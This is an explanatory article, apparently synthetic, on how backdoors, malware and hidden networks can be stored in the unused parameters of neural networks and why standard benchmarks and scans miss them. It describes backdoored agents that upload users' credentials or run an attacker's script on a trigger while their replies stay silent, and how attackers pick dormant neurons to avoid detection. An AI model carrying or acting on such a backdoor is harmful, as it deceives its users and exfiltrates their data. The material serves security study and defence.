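# Malicious functions hidden in the unused parameters of neural networks, and why standard tests miss them

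## Parameters, hidden payloads and standard tests

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The function depends on numbers called *parameters* or *weights*. An ordinary image classifier has millions of them, and a large language model has billions. Training sets these numbers automatically, and nobody can tell what the network will do just by reading them. People who obtain a network from someone else therefore judge it mostly by running it on examples.

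Trained networks tend to depend very little on many of their parameters. An *unused parameter* is one whose change or removal barely alters the network's outputs on a stated set of ordinary inputs. The choice of inputs matters because a parameter can have almost no effect on any photograph in a test set but still determine the output on a photograph outside it. Someone who controls training, or who can edit the finished weights, can use these parameters to hide a *payload*, meaning a file, a second network, or a behaviour that appears only on an input the attacker has chosen.

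### A network with six weights

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, explain the machinery with a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two *neurons* in a middle *layer* (a row of neurons that all read from the row before), and one output neuron. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

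h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₂₁x₂)

h₂ = φ(w₁₂x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

output = φ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

Suppose φ, as is common, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Let w₁₁, w₂₁ and w₁₂ be 1, w₂₂ be −1, v₁ be 0.5 and v₂ be 0. For the input (1, 3), the first neuron gives 4, and the second gives 0 because 1 − 3 is negative. The output is 0.5 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 2.

Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. Liu and colleagues use half the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer, so if the correct answer here is 3, the loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

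w ← w − α∇E

where E is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. With α at 0.05, one step raises v₁ to 0.7, w₁₁ to 1.025 and w₂₁ to 1.075, and the output climbs from 2 to 2.975. Training repeats this over a great many examples. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure, resumed on a finished network with new data. It is popular because it is cheap: Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put it at a few hours on one graphics processor for many image tasks, where training from scratch can take weeks on many.

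The three weights that lead into and out of the second neuron did not change in that step. The neuron's output was zero, so small changes to those weights could not have improved the answer. Suppose that every ordinary input, like (1, 3), has x₂ larger than x₁. The second neuron is then *dormant*, meaning that switching it off changes nothing on ordinary inputs. Someone with access to the file can set v₂ to 50, and the network's outputs on ordinary inputs stay exactly the same. On the input (3, 1), however, the second neuron outputs 2 and adds 100 to the network's output.

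In real networks, idle neurons seldom output exactly zero, and ordinary inputs do not follow such a simple rule.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

The edit to v₂ creates a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input matches a pattern called the *trigger*. In the toy network, the trigger is any input with x₁ well above x₂. Triggers in published experiments include a sticker on a stop sign and the year in the date line that a language model reads.

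Studies of these attacks often report two scores. *Clean accuracy* is the share of examples the model gets right on a *clean test set*, which consists of held-out ordinary examples without triggers. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Not every study reports how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, but this rate also matters because a backdoor that activates at random is much easier to find.

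In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the buyer sets a target accuracy and accepts the network if it reaches that target on held-out examples. The attacker must deliver weights that pass this check but give a different answer from an honestly trained network whenever the trigger is present. The attacker does not need to see the buyer's test set, because the backdoor acts on triggered examples, which the test set need not include.

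*Neural Trojans*, published the same year, was an early description of the same threat and took its vocabulary from chip design. Companies that buy circuit designs from outside vendors already faced the risk of "hardware Trojans", malicious circuitry that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. Liu and colleagues considered the same risk when the purchased design is a trained network. In their example, a vendor sells a face recogniser for a door lock and has trained it to accept a spy as a member of staff. The buyer has test photographs of the staff but none of the spy. The buyer also has no trusted copy of the network for comparison, and because every network makes some mistakes, a stray error does not prove tampering.

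Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To 60,000 ordinary training images they added 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts, all with a label of the attacker's choosing. They trained ten networks this way, one for each possible label, and one clean network. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77% in the tampered networks against 97.97% in the clean one, a difference of 20 images in 10,000. The printed fours produced the chosen label 99.2% of the time. (One of the ten networks had "4" as its chosen label, which is hardly an attack, but leaving it out would barely change the average.)

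The defences in the paper also did fairly well. Further training on 12,000 ordinary images cut the attack success rate to 5.9% and lowered accuracy by about two points. A filter on the inputs caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of ordinary images. These results may not hold for later attacks, because the network was tiny by present standards and the attacker had done nothing to prepare for either defence.

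### What each payload needs in order to do harm

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier. The classifier lost less than one point of accuracy, and none of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal raised an alarm. Malware stored this way is inert, because running a network only multiplies and adds its weights and never executes them as code. To do harm, the attacker needs a separate program on the victim's machine that locates the hidden file, reassembles it and launches it. That program is ordinary software, so standard security tools have a chance of catching it. The attacker still benefits, because the bulky and incriminating part is delivered where few people look.

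Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, encode data in the order of a language model's weights and extract it with a separate script that contains no information specific to the payload. A defender can also reorder the weights, in a way that preserves what the model computes but scrambles any data hidden in them.

Attackers can also use a model's parameters to steal data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a supplier of training code who never sees the customer's data. The code makes the model memorise that data, the customer publishes the model, and the supplier reads the data back out of the weights. One text classifier in the paper leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. The supplier reads the weights on their own computer, so a later scan of the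 victim's machine would find nothing. In a variant, the attacker recovers the data without obtaining the weights, by sending the model specially prepared queries.

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) describes a way to train one set of weights to perform two tasks. In their normal order, the weights perform a public task. A secret key determines how to reshuffle the weights within each layer, and the reshuffled network performs a different task. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. With ResNet50, an image classifier of about 25.6 million parameters, one pair of tasks reached accuracies of 94.33% and 75.15%, against 94.45% and 75.14% for networks trained on each task alone. The paper gives the example of an industrial spy who smuggles a proprietary model out of a company inside a harmless-looking public release. This harms the company,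 but anyone who runs the file without the key gets the public network and is unharmed.

Triggered behaviour, by contrast, needs no key or separate malicious program. The trigger arrives as part of an input, and the user sets off the behaviour by running the model as usual. The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger if it is something that turns up in ordinary use, such as a date or the name of a software project. In an image classifier, the result is a wrong label. Triggered behaviour can do more harm in *agents*, language models whose outputs a surrounding program carries out as commands. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote a handful of dormant neurons so that an agent emits a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The command can be short because the script can then do whatever the agent has permission to do. The attack works only if the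 output matches the format that the surrounding program accepts as a command, so the same words have no effect in a chat window.

### Who the attacker may be

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by what they control. Three of its categories matter for hidden payloads: control of the training data, the model's parameters, and the training code. Real attackers have different combinations of these.

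A training contractor has nearly every means of tampering with a network. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer without enough computing power sends the contractor a dataset and a network design and receives trained weights. The contractor can add examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand, but can't change the design or access the customer's private test set. The code supplier in Song and colleagues' scenario has less control, because the supplier can't observe the code running on someone else's machine, but can still influence training through that code.

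A publisher of weights has even more freedom than the contractor, because no customer has set any requirements. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) study a publisher who trains an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year, then offers it on a public repository. This attacker controls the data and the whole training procedure, but not the user's prompts, the machine the agent runs on or any monitoring there.

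Other attackers act after training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, someone who hijacks a publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download between a mirror and the user. They can all rewrite the weights file but can't see what the victim later does with it. People who repackage popular models in compressed form can also rewrite the weights, as can an insider at the company that built the model who has write access before release. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) points out that an insider's colleagues usually know how the training was supposed to go, which gives them some information to use when they try to clean the model.

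An attacker can also tamper with a model through *federated learning*, in which many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them into one model. A malicious participant controls its own examples, labels and updates, but its changes must still have an effect after the server averages them with everyone else's. *SABRE-FL* (2025) assumes by default that the attacker controls a quarter of the participants, which is generous to the attacker for a large public system.

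The weakest attackers can only poison data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attacker who can alter a dataset at will before releasing it but does not know the network's design or its loss. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an even weaker attacker, who cannot touch an agent's training records and instead tampers with the environment in which the developer collects them.

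These differences affect what the evidence can show about unused parameters. Someone who edits finished weights can choose dormant neurons to carry the payload. Someone who controls training can push the payload towards particular weights, for instance by adding a term to the loss. Someone who only poisons data cannot choose where training stores the behaviour, and it may well end up in parameters that ordinary inputs also use. A successful data-poisoning attack is therefore good evidence that a network has room for a hidden behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour is stored in unused parameters.

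Training on poisoned conversations and editing weights directly also require different amounts of data. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models on varying mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations. No model acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and success became common from about 1,000, whatever their share of the total. When poisoned conversations outnumbered ordinary ones, most of the models that had acquired the backdoor also misbehaved without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues, who edited weights directly, needed seven neurons and 23 recorded agent sessions to reach a 98.8% attack success rate on one model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and payloads and measured success differently.

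### What a buyer normally checks

A buyer usually starts with benchmark scores, which are a model's results on public sets of test questions, and may add safety evaluations, which test for problems such as false claims, social bias or failure to refuse harmful requests. Official advice is similar. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, recommends trusted sources, published safety evaluations, performance tests, safe file formats, checksums and scanners. According to its change log, the March 2026 revision added performance testing to verify that a model behaves as expected, among other changes. The guidance lists both backdoors and malware in weights as risks, but says that the effectiveness of the available security tools is hard to verify.

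A checksum is a short number computed from a file, used to check whether the file changed on its way from the publisher. It can detect tampering by someone who intercepts the file, but not a payload the publisher built in, because the publisher's checksum is computed from the file that already contains the payload.

File scans look for malicious code rather than backdoors in the weights. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, passes every uploaded file through a malware scanner, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes a second check for pickle, a common format for saving weights that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. This check lists the software components that the file would call on. Both are sensible precautions against real attacks, some of which have turned up on public repositories. But a backdoor in the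 weights consists of ordinary numbers stored where numbers belong, so even a format that can hold only numbers can contain one.

Pallakonda and colleagues ran their backdoored agents through 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The larger agents, with 8 billion parameters, averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The smaller ones fell about six points below it, which a careful buyer might have noticed, though a lower average would not show that the cause was a backdoor. On four safety and factuality benchmarks, the researchers also compared the backdoored agents with agents fine-tuned on only the harmless half of the same data. They found no consistent difference, and on one of the four the backdoored agents scored higher. Yet the backdoored agents carried out the upload on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and under standard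 settings their replies never mentioned it. The benchmarks measure average performance in ordinary use, where the two kinds of agent behave alike. A monitor that inspected each command before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, but the researchers tried it on only one payload.

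## Measurements of how much of a trained network is unused

An attacker who edits finished weights needs parameters that can change without affecting benchmark scores. Estimates of the share of such parameters in a network range from almost none to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things. Some count weights they can set to zero. Others count neurons that stay inactive, directions a layer's inputs never take, spare bits at the end of each stored number, or whole sub-networks the model seldom runs. All of these counts also depend on the data researchers run through the model.

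### Prunable weights

Pruning sets a chosen share of a network's weights to zero, and researchers then measure how much worse the network performs. For language models, they usually measure *perplexity*, which is how uncertain the model's predictions of the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) are in real text. A perplexity of 6 means the predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens, so lower is better.

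*AutoAssumption* (2026) compares published pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, an older model with a perplexity of 5.68 on Wikipedia text. Removing 10% of the weights raises perplexity to about 5.7 or 5.8. Removing 40% raises it to between 6.2 and 6.4 with the better methods. Removing 50% lowers average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 60.4% to about 55%. Perhaps a tenth of this model's weights are close to unused, and each further cut reduces performance more.

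*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has a perplexity of 6.93 before pruning. Removing 70% of the weights in a single pass raised perplexity to 20.43 with the best of three standard methods. Removing weights gradually while training the rest gave 9.00 at 70% and 23.39 at 99%. Retraining changed the surviving weights so that they could make up for the missing ones, so the 99% result does not mean that 99% of the weights had been idle. The single-pass results are a better guide to what an attacker will find in a finished network.

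Pruning can also look harmless when a test leaves out the abilities it damages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili, so someone who tested only in English might think that half the network was spare. Multiple-choice questions also hid some of the damage. On 39% of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer both with and without a list of options, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer produced the answer unaided.

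### Dormant neurons

Most counts of idle neurons in language models cover the *feed-forward layers*, which process each token separately. A neuron's output is called its *activation*, and on any one token many activations are zero or nearly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B are zero. That model's neurons output zero whenever the sum of their inputs is negative, as in the toy network. Most current models use a smoother function that rarely gives exactly zero. For these models, *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that software can skip 40–50% of activations with little loss of accuracy.

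These percentages measure how many neurons are inactive on a single token, and different neurons are inactive on the next token. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons inactive on one example were inactive on every example in the test set.

The share of neurons that stay idle throughout a dataset varies greatly between models. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of OPT-66B, an early open model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Such a neuron either cannot be activated or responds to a pattern too rare to have appeared in the text. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a neuron as dead if its activation stayed at or near zero throughout the data. In the first block of layers, they found that 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5%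 in Phi-2, but at most 0.05% in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models.

The training method can leave some neurons dead. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, show that Muon, a popular algorithm for computing training updates, can keep some neurons' updates so small that they never contribute much. They classed a neuron as dead if both its activation and its learning signal were very small. About 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. Nearly all of these neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, which makes them better candidates for unused parameters than neurons idle on a single dataset. Dewulf and colleagues call the count preliminary, and they did not test rare languages.

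Zeng and colleagues, whose attack on agents rewrites dormant neurons, measured dormancy by its effect on predictions. They switched off a set of neurons and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability with the neurons off, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if no probability changed. If two tokens each had a probability of 50% and now have 52% and 48%, the divergence is about 0.0008.

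To choose the neurons, Zeng and colleagues ran each model over more than a million token positions from ordinary agent sessions and other prompts. They recorded each neuron's largest contribution to the output of the last feed-forward layer and kept the 256 neurons whose largest contributions were smallest. From these, they built a set one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that changed predictions least when switched off together with those already in the set. On 20,000 positions from separate data, switching off 128 neurons chosen this way kept the mean divergence below 0.001 in Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B. Choosing the 128 neurons with the smallest outputs from the same 256 did much worse.

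That is about 1% of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron's layer, but the attack on that model needed only seven. The mean divergence can also be low when a few positions change a lot, since a divergence of 5 at one position in 10,000 would add only 0.0005 to the mean. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a neuron that looks dormant on short prompts may become active in a long agent session.

### Empty directions

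A layer can have unused capacity even when each of its weights affects the output. Suppose a neuron receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal on ordinary inputs. Setting either weight to zero would change the neuron's output. But adding 50 to the first weight and subtracting 50 from the second would not, because 50x₁ − 50x₂ = 0. Ordinary inputs have no component along the direction (1, −1), so the edit changes the output only on unusual inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

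The same holds for a whole layer with weight matrix W. If u is a direction with u·x = 0 for every ordinary input x, then for any vector a:

(W + auᵀ)x = Wx + a(u·x) = Wx

An attacker can choose a freely, and the edit takes effect only on inputs that have some component along u.

One way to look for unused directions in a model's internal states is to record those states on sample text and compute how much they vary along each direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) does this at three depths and classes about 94% of directions in a Llama model, and 86–88% in a Qwen model, as empty. But it used only 200 prompts, so with one recorded state per prompt, at most 199 directions could show any variation, however many the model uses on other text.

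Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how much predictions depend on these directions. Quemy compressed the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, into fewer dimensions and checked how well the model still predicted text. Six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. A better compression method might lower that figure, though the stronger methods Quemy tried helped only when few dimensions remained.

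The variance of the data along a direction was a poor guide to that direction's importance. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions held 90% of the variance, yet removing the variation along them did no harm. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Rare tokens explain much of this, because they may depend on directions that have little variance on average. Eight dimensions were enough to preserve the typical prediction among the most frequent quarter of tokens, but the rarest quarter required more than 128.

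### Low-order bits

The *low-order bits* of a stored number are like the last decimal places of a written one. Changing a weight from 0.73518264 to 0.73518911 barely affects the sum it is part of. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) measures how many of these bits can hold other data by overwriting the lowest n bits of every weight and increasing n until accuracy drops by 1%. The capacity is then n − 1 bits per weight. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites capacities of 19 to 27 bits per 32-bit weight, in models from linear regression to image classifiers. At 19 bits, a network of 25 million weights could hold about 59 megabytes of other data.

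Developers usually release language models with 16 bits per weight, which leaves less to overwrite. Experiments on quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits, give an indirect idea of how much precision these models need. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models, in which one 8-bit format caused no measurable loss and another caused a loss of 1–3%. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights kept about 97–98% of its average score in two formats and somewhat less in a third.

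Even so, an attacker couldn't necessarily fill the other 12 bits of a 16-bit weight, because rounding picks the nearest available value, whereas hidden data sets an arbitrary one and so causes a larger error. Singh and Sajjad found that quantisation typically reduced accuracy by 1–4%, but 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% at judging whether film reviews were positive. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantisation reduced performance most in languages with little training data and in those with non-Latin scripts.

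### Rarely selected experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces a single feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called *experts*. For each token, a *router* scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. In each of its 40 layers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts and selects eight per token. Chen and Yao calculate in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) that experts hold about 90% of the model's parameters, and that a token uses only 3% of the expert parameters.

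The selection of experts changes from token to token, so the 97% left unused for any one token is not all spare room. Chen and Yao ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code through the model. In each run, at most one expert per layer was never used. A model eleven times larger, with 512 experts per layer, typically had one unused expert per layer.

Experts are used unevenly, though. In three other models, *MoE-Sieve* (2026) found that the busiest quarter received between 37% and 53% of the traffic. Which experts are busiest depends on the text. In Chen and Yao's model, the 64 experts used most on prose overlapped by 16% with the 64 used most on code, compared with the 25% expected from random selection.

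Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) show in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that experts scored as unimportant on English text can be important for Lithuanian. They scored the experts in four models by how heavily the router weighted them and how large their outputs were, then removed the lowest-scoring quarter. When the scores came from English text, reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One pruned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered 93.3% of English questions correctly, a point below the original, but its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

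Scoring the experts on Lithuanian text avoided most of this loss and reduced English comprehension little or not at all. The experts kept under the two sets of scores were 90–94% the same, so the damage came from the few that differed. In the last layers, eight experts accounted for 55–72% of the selections on Lithuanian text, compared with 19–39% on English text.

An attacker who overwrites such experts could therefore leave a model that passes an English test but fails a Lithuanian one. A defender who deletes them could also damage the model's other abilities. In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in experts that the router seldom selected on one task, and found that removing those experts made the model much worse at unrelated tasks.

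### Why size, activity and effect disagree

Deleting the smallest weights is the simplest way to prune, but a small weight can have a large effect. Jang and colleagues use a standard approximation for how much the loss rises when weight wᵢ becomes zero:

increase in loss ≈ ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

The factor Hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight moves. The formula omits the gradient because it is close to zero after training. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1,000 gives a loss increase of 5, while a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.001 gives 0.002. The approximation is reliable only for small changes and treats each weight separately, but it shows why a weight's size alone is misleading.

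Jang and colleagues found that removing the smallest 70% of weights from LLaMA-2-7B raised its perplexity from 5.47 to about 44,000. Removing the same share with Wanda, a method that also accounts for the size of each weight's inputs, raised perplexity to 70.

Large weights are not always important either. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few known "super weights" to zero in OLMo-1B, and perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Setting the largest weights in five other models to zero had no measurable effect. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that removing whole neurons with the largest weights does some damage, but far less than removing the same number of "keystone" neurons, which causes a collapse.

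A few parts of a network seem to matter on almost any input. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies experts whose removal makes a model repeat itself and lose the ability to reason, and finds mostly the same ones on English, Chinese, mathematics and code. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a case in which removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B broke the model.

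Activity, like size, can be a misleading measure of whether a neuron is used. A neuron's contribution to the next layer is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so an activation of 0.01 with an outgoing weight of 1,000 contributes more than an activation of 2 with a weight of 1. Later layers may then amplify that contribution or leave it with no effect on the output. When Quemy nudged GPT-2's internal state along its eight most variable directions, predictions shifted by an average KL divergence of 0.12. Nudges of the same size shifted predictions by 0.56 along random directions and by 6.0 along the directions to which predictions were most sensitive.

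A neuron with almost no output may still receive a gradient, as *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out for networks that learn by trial and error. Further training can then change the neuron, which matters to an attacker who wants a payload to remain unchanged.

Testing neurons one at a time can overstate how many an attacker could safely rewrite at once. If two neurons do the same job, switching off either one may change nothing, so each looks dormant, but switching off both removes the function. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each candidate together with the neurons they had already selected.

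## Theory of spare capacity: why clean tests cannot see a hidden function

Counts of prunable weights and dormant neurons show that trained networks have spare capacity, but they don't show when an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives an exact condition for when this is possible if the attacker can only add examples to the training data.

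### Memorisation capacity

The learner sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, using a classifier it chooses from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers. One member of the family, h*, labels every input correctly. The attacker knows h* and the distribution of ordinary inputs, and picks a target class and a trigger. The trigger must leave the correct label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does. The attacker then takes random examples of the other class, adds the trigger, labels them with the target class and inserts them into the training set. The learner picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the combined set.

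The attack counts as a success only if some classifier in the family makes no errors on the combined set. The learner must also end up, with high probability, with a classifier that puts nearly all triggered examples in the target class, however many clean examples there are. Given enough clean examples, that classifier will also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

Whether this is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call *memorisation capacity*. Take k sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that do not overlap. The family can memorise them on top of h* if, for every way of assigning +1 or −1 to the sets, it contains a classifier g such that

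g(x) = the label assigned to Xᵢ, for every x in Xᵢ

P[g(x) = h*(x)] = 1, for x drawn from the ordinary inputs

The capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It never exceeds the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of a family's flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists whenever the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the available triggers can produce. The attacker needs a number of poisoned examples on the order of

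(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where V is the VC dimension, δ is the acceptable chance that the attack fails, and ε is the acceptable share of triggered inputs that escape it. The size of the clean training set does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny. A capacity of k leaves room for k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

They also prove the converse, that the attack is impossible when the capacity is zero. The correct classifier, h*, already gives triggered inputs their true label, so a capacity of one requires only one more classifier in the family, which gives those inputs the target label and agrees with h* on ordinary inputs. A successful attack needs such a classifier, and when the capacity is zero, the family doesn't contain one.

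### A model with three weights

Consider a linear classifier that computes a score from three numbers and answers +1 if the score is positive:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 50x₃

On ordinary inputs, x₁ and x₂ range evenly between 0 and 10, and x₃ is always 0, like a pixel that is black in every photograph. The original model has weights (2, −1, 0). An attacker changes the third weight to −50. Both models output 5 for the input (3, 1, 0). When the trigger sets x₃ to 1, the original model still outputs 5, but the tampered model outputs −45. Clean scores lie between −10 and 20, so the trigger makes every score from the tampered model negative.

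On every clean input the third term is −50 × 0, so the two models give identical scores. A clean test set of ten million examples is therefore no better than one of ten. Any statistic a tester computes from clean outputs, including confidence scores, will also be the same. The test's *distinguishing advantage*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much better than guessing it distinguishes a tampered model from a clean one, is exactly zero. White-box access, meaning access to all the weights, would help here because −50 stands out beside 2 and −1. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that some deep networks can hide a backdoor even from someone with this access.

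With a third weight of +50, the trigger would make every score positive. The attacker can therefore give triggered inputs either label without changing a clean output, so the capacity is at least one. Manoj and Blum show that if clean data span only s of the d input dimensions, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. The attacker can use any trigger at right angles to the clean data.

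The attacker may not even need to know which dimensions are unused. A random direction works with high probability if d is at least on the order of

s log(s/δ) / γ²

where γ is the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean input. On average, a random direction of length 1 has a share s/d of its squared length in the dimensions that the clean data fill. If s is 10 and d is 100,000, the part of the trigger in those dimensions has a length of about 0.01. When that is well below the margin, the trigger can't change an input's correct label, and almost all of it lies where the clean data place no constraint on the weights.

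An attacker who can only poison data has to get training to produce the third weight. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough. When a linear model is trained with a standard penalty on large weights and the clean data leave a direction unused, training splits into two problems. The clean data determine the weights they use, and the poisoned example determines the weight along the unused direction. The resulting model matches the clean model on every ordinary input.

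In the three-weight model, suppose the poisoned example is (0, 0, r) with the label −1. Training then chooses w₃ to minimise

½w₃² + C × max(0, 1 + r w₃)

where C sets how much errors matter compared with the penalty. The minimum is at w₃ = −Cr while r is below 1/√C, and at w₃ = −1/r above that. With C at 1, the largest third weight this example can produce is −1, when r is 1. The attacker would then need a trigger with x₃ above 20 to flip every input, whereas someone who can edit the file just writes −50.

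Raising r to 10 shrinks the learned weight to −0.1, so a stronger trigger in training can produce a weaker backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for linear classifiers. Once the poisoned examples are far from the decision boundary, they barely influence the weights. The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, trained on two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned. For a fixed test trigger, the attack success rate rose with the strength of the training trigger, peaked and then fell.

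### Fine-tuning and weight decay

Fine-tuning on clean data does not touch the third weight. For any loss L, its gradient on one example is

∂L/∂w₃ = (∂L/∂score) × x₃

which is zero because x₃ is zero. Neither a higher learning rate nor more clean examples will change that. In a deep network, the same is true of first-layer weights that read an input which is always zero.

*Weight decay* does reach it. Many training procedures shrink every weight by a small fraction c at each step. The gradient replenishes the weights that clean data use, but an unused weight just keeps shrinking:

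w₃ after n steps = w₃ at the start × (1 − c)ⁿ

If c is 0.00001, the weight's size falls from 50 to about 45 after 10,000 steps, and the backdoor still works on every input. If c is 0.001, it falls to about 0.002 in the same number of steps. The backdoor starts to fail after about 900 steps, when the weight's size drops below 20, the highest clean score. After about 2,300 steps it drops below 5, and the triggered input (3, 1, 1) gets its correct label back.

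Common training software sets c to the learning rate times a decay coefficient, so a rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.1 give the slower of these two cases. An attacker who expected the faster decay could start with a larger weight, but it would have to start at about 440,000 to stay above 20 for all 10,000 steps, and anyone who looked at the weights would easily notice it. In a real network, fine-tuning also changes the later layers that process the trigger's signal, so researchers have to measure the hidden function's survival by experiment.

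### Noise in the unused direction

In real inputs, x₃ is rarely exactly zero. Suppose that on clean inputs it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The third term then typically shifts the score up or down by about 0.5. The input (3, 1, 0.01) scores 4.5 instead of 5, and inputs close to the decision boundary can change class. About 2% of clean inputs get the wrong label. Anyone with a copy of the model without the third term would quickly notice the difference, but a buyer without that copy would see 98% accuracy and might well accept it.

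By the formal definition, this noise cuts the memorisation capacity to zero, because no classifier with a nonzero third weight agrees with the correct one on all ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum's converse then rules out only attacks in which the classifier makes no training errors. Zero capacity therefore offers limited reassurance, because the trigger still flips every input and an attacker may accept losing two points of accuracy.

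Capacity can also be positive when ordinary inputs fill the entire space. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a classifier can switch labels up to d times across that interval. If the correct classifier needs only s switches, the attacker can use two of the spare ones to flip the label at a single point, which a random input has zero probability of hitting. Each such point uses two switches, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

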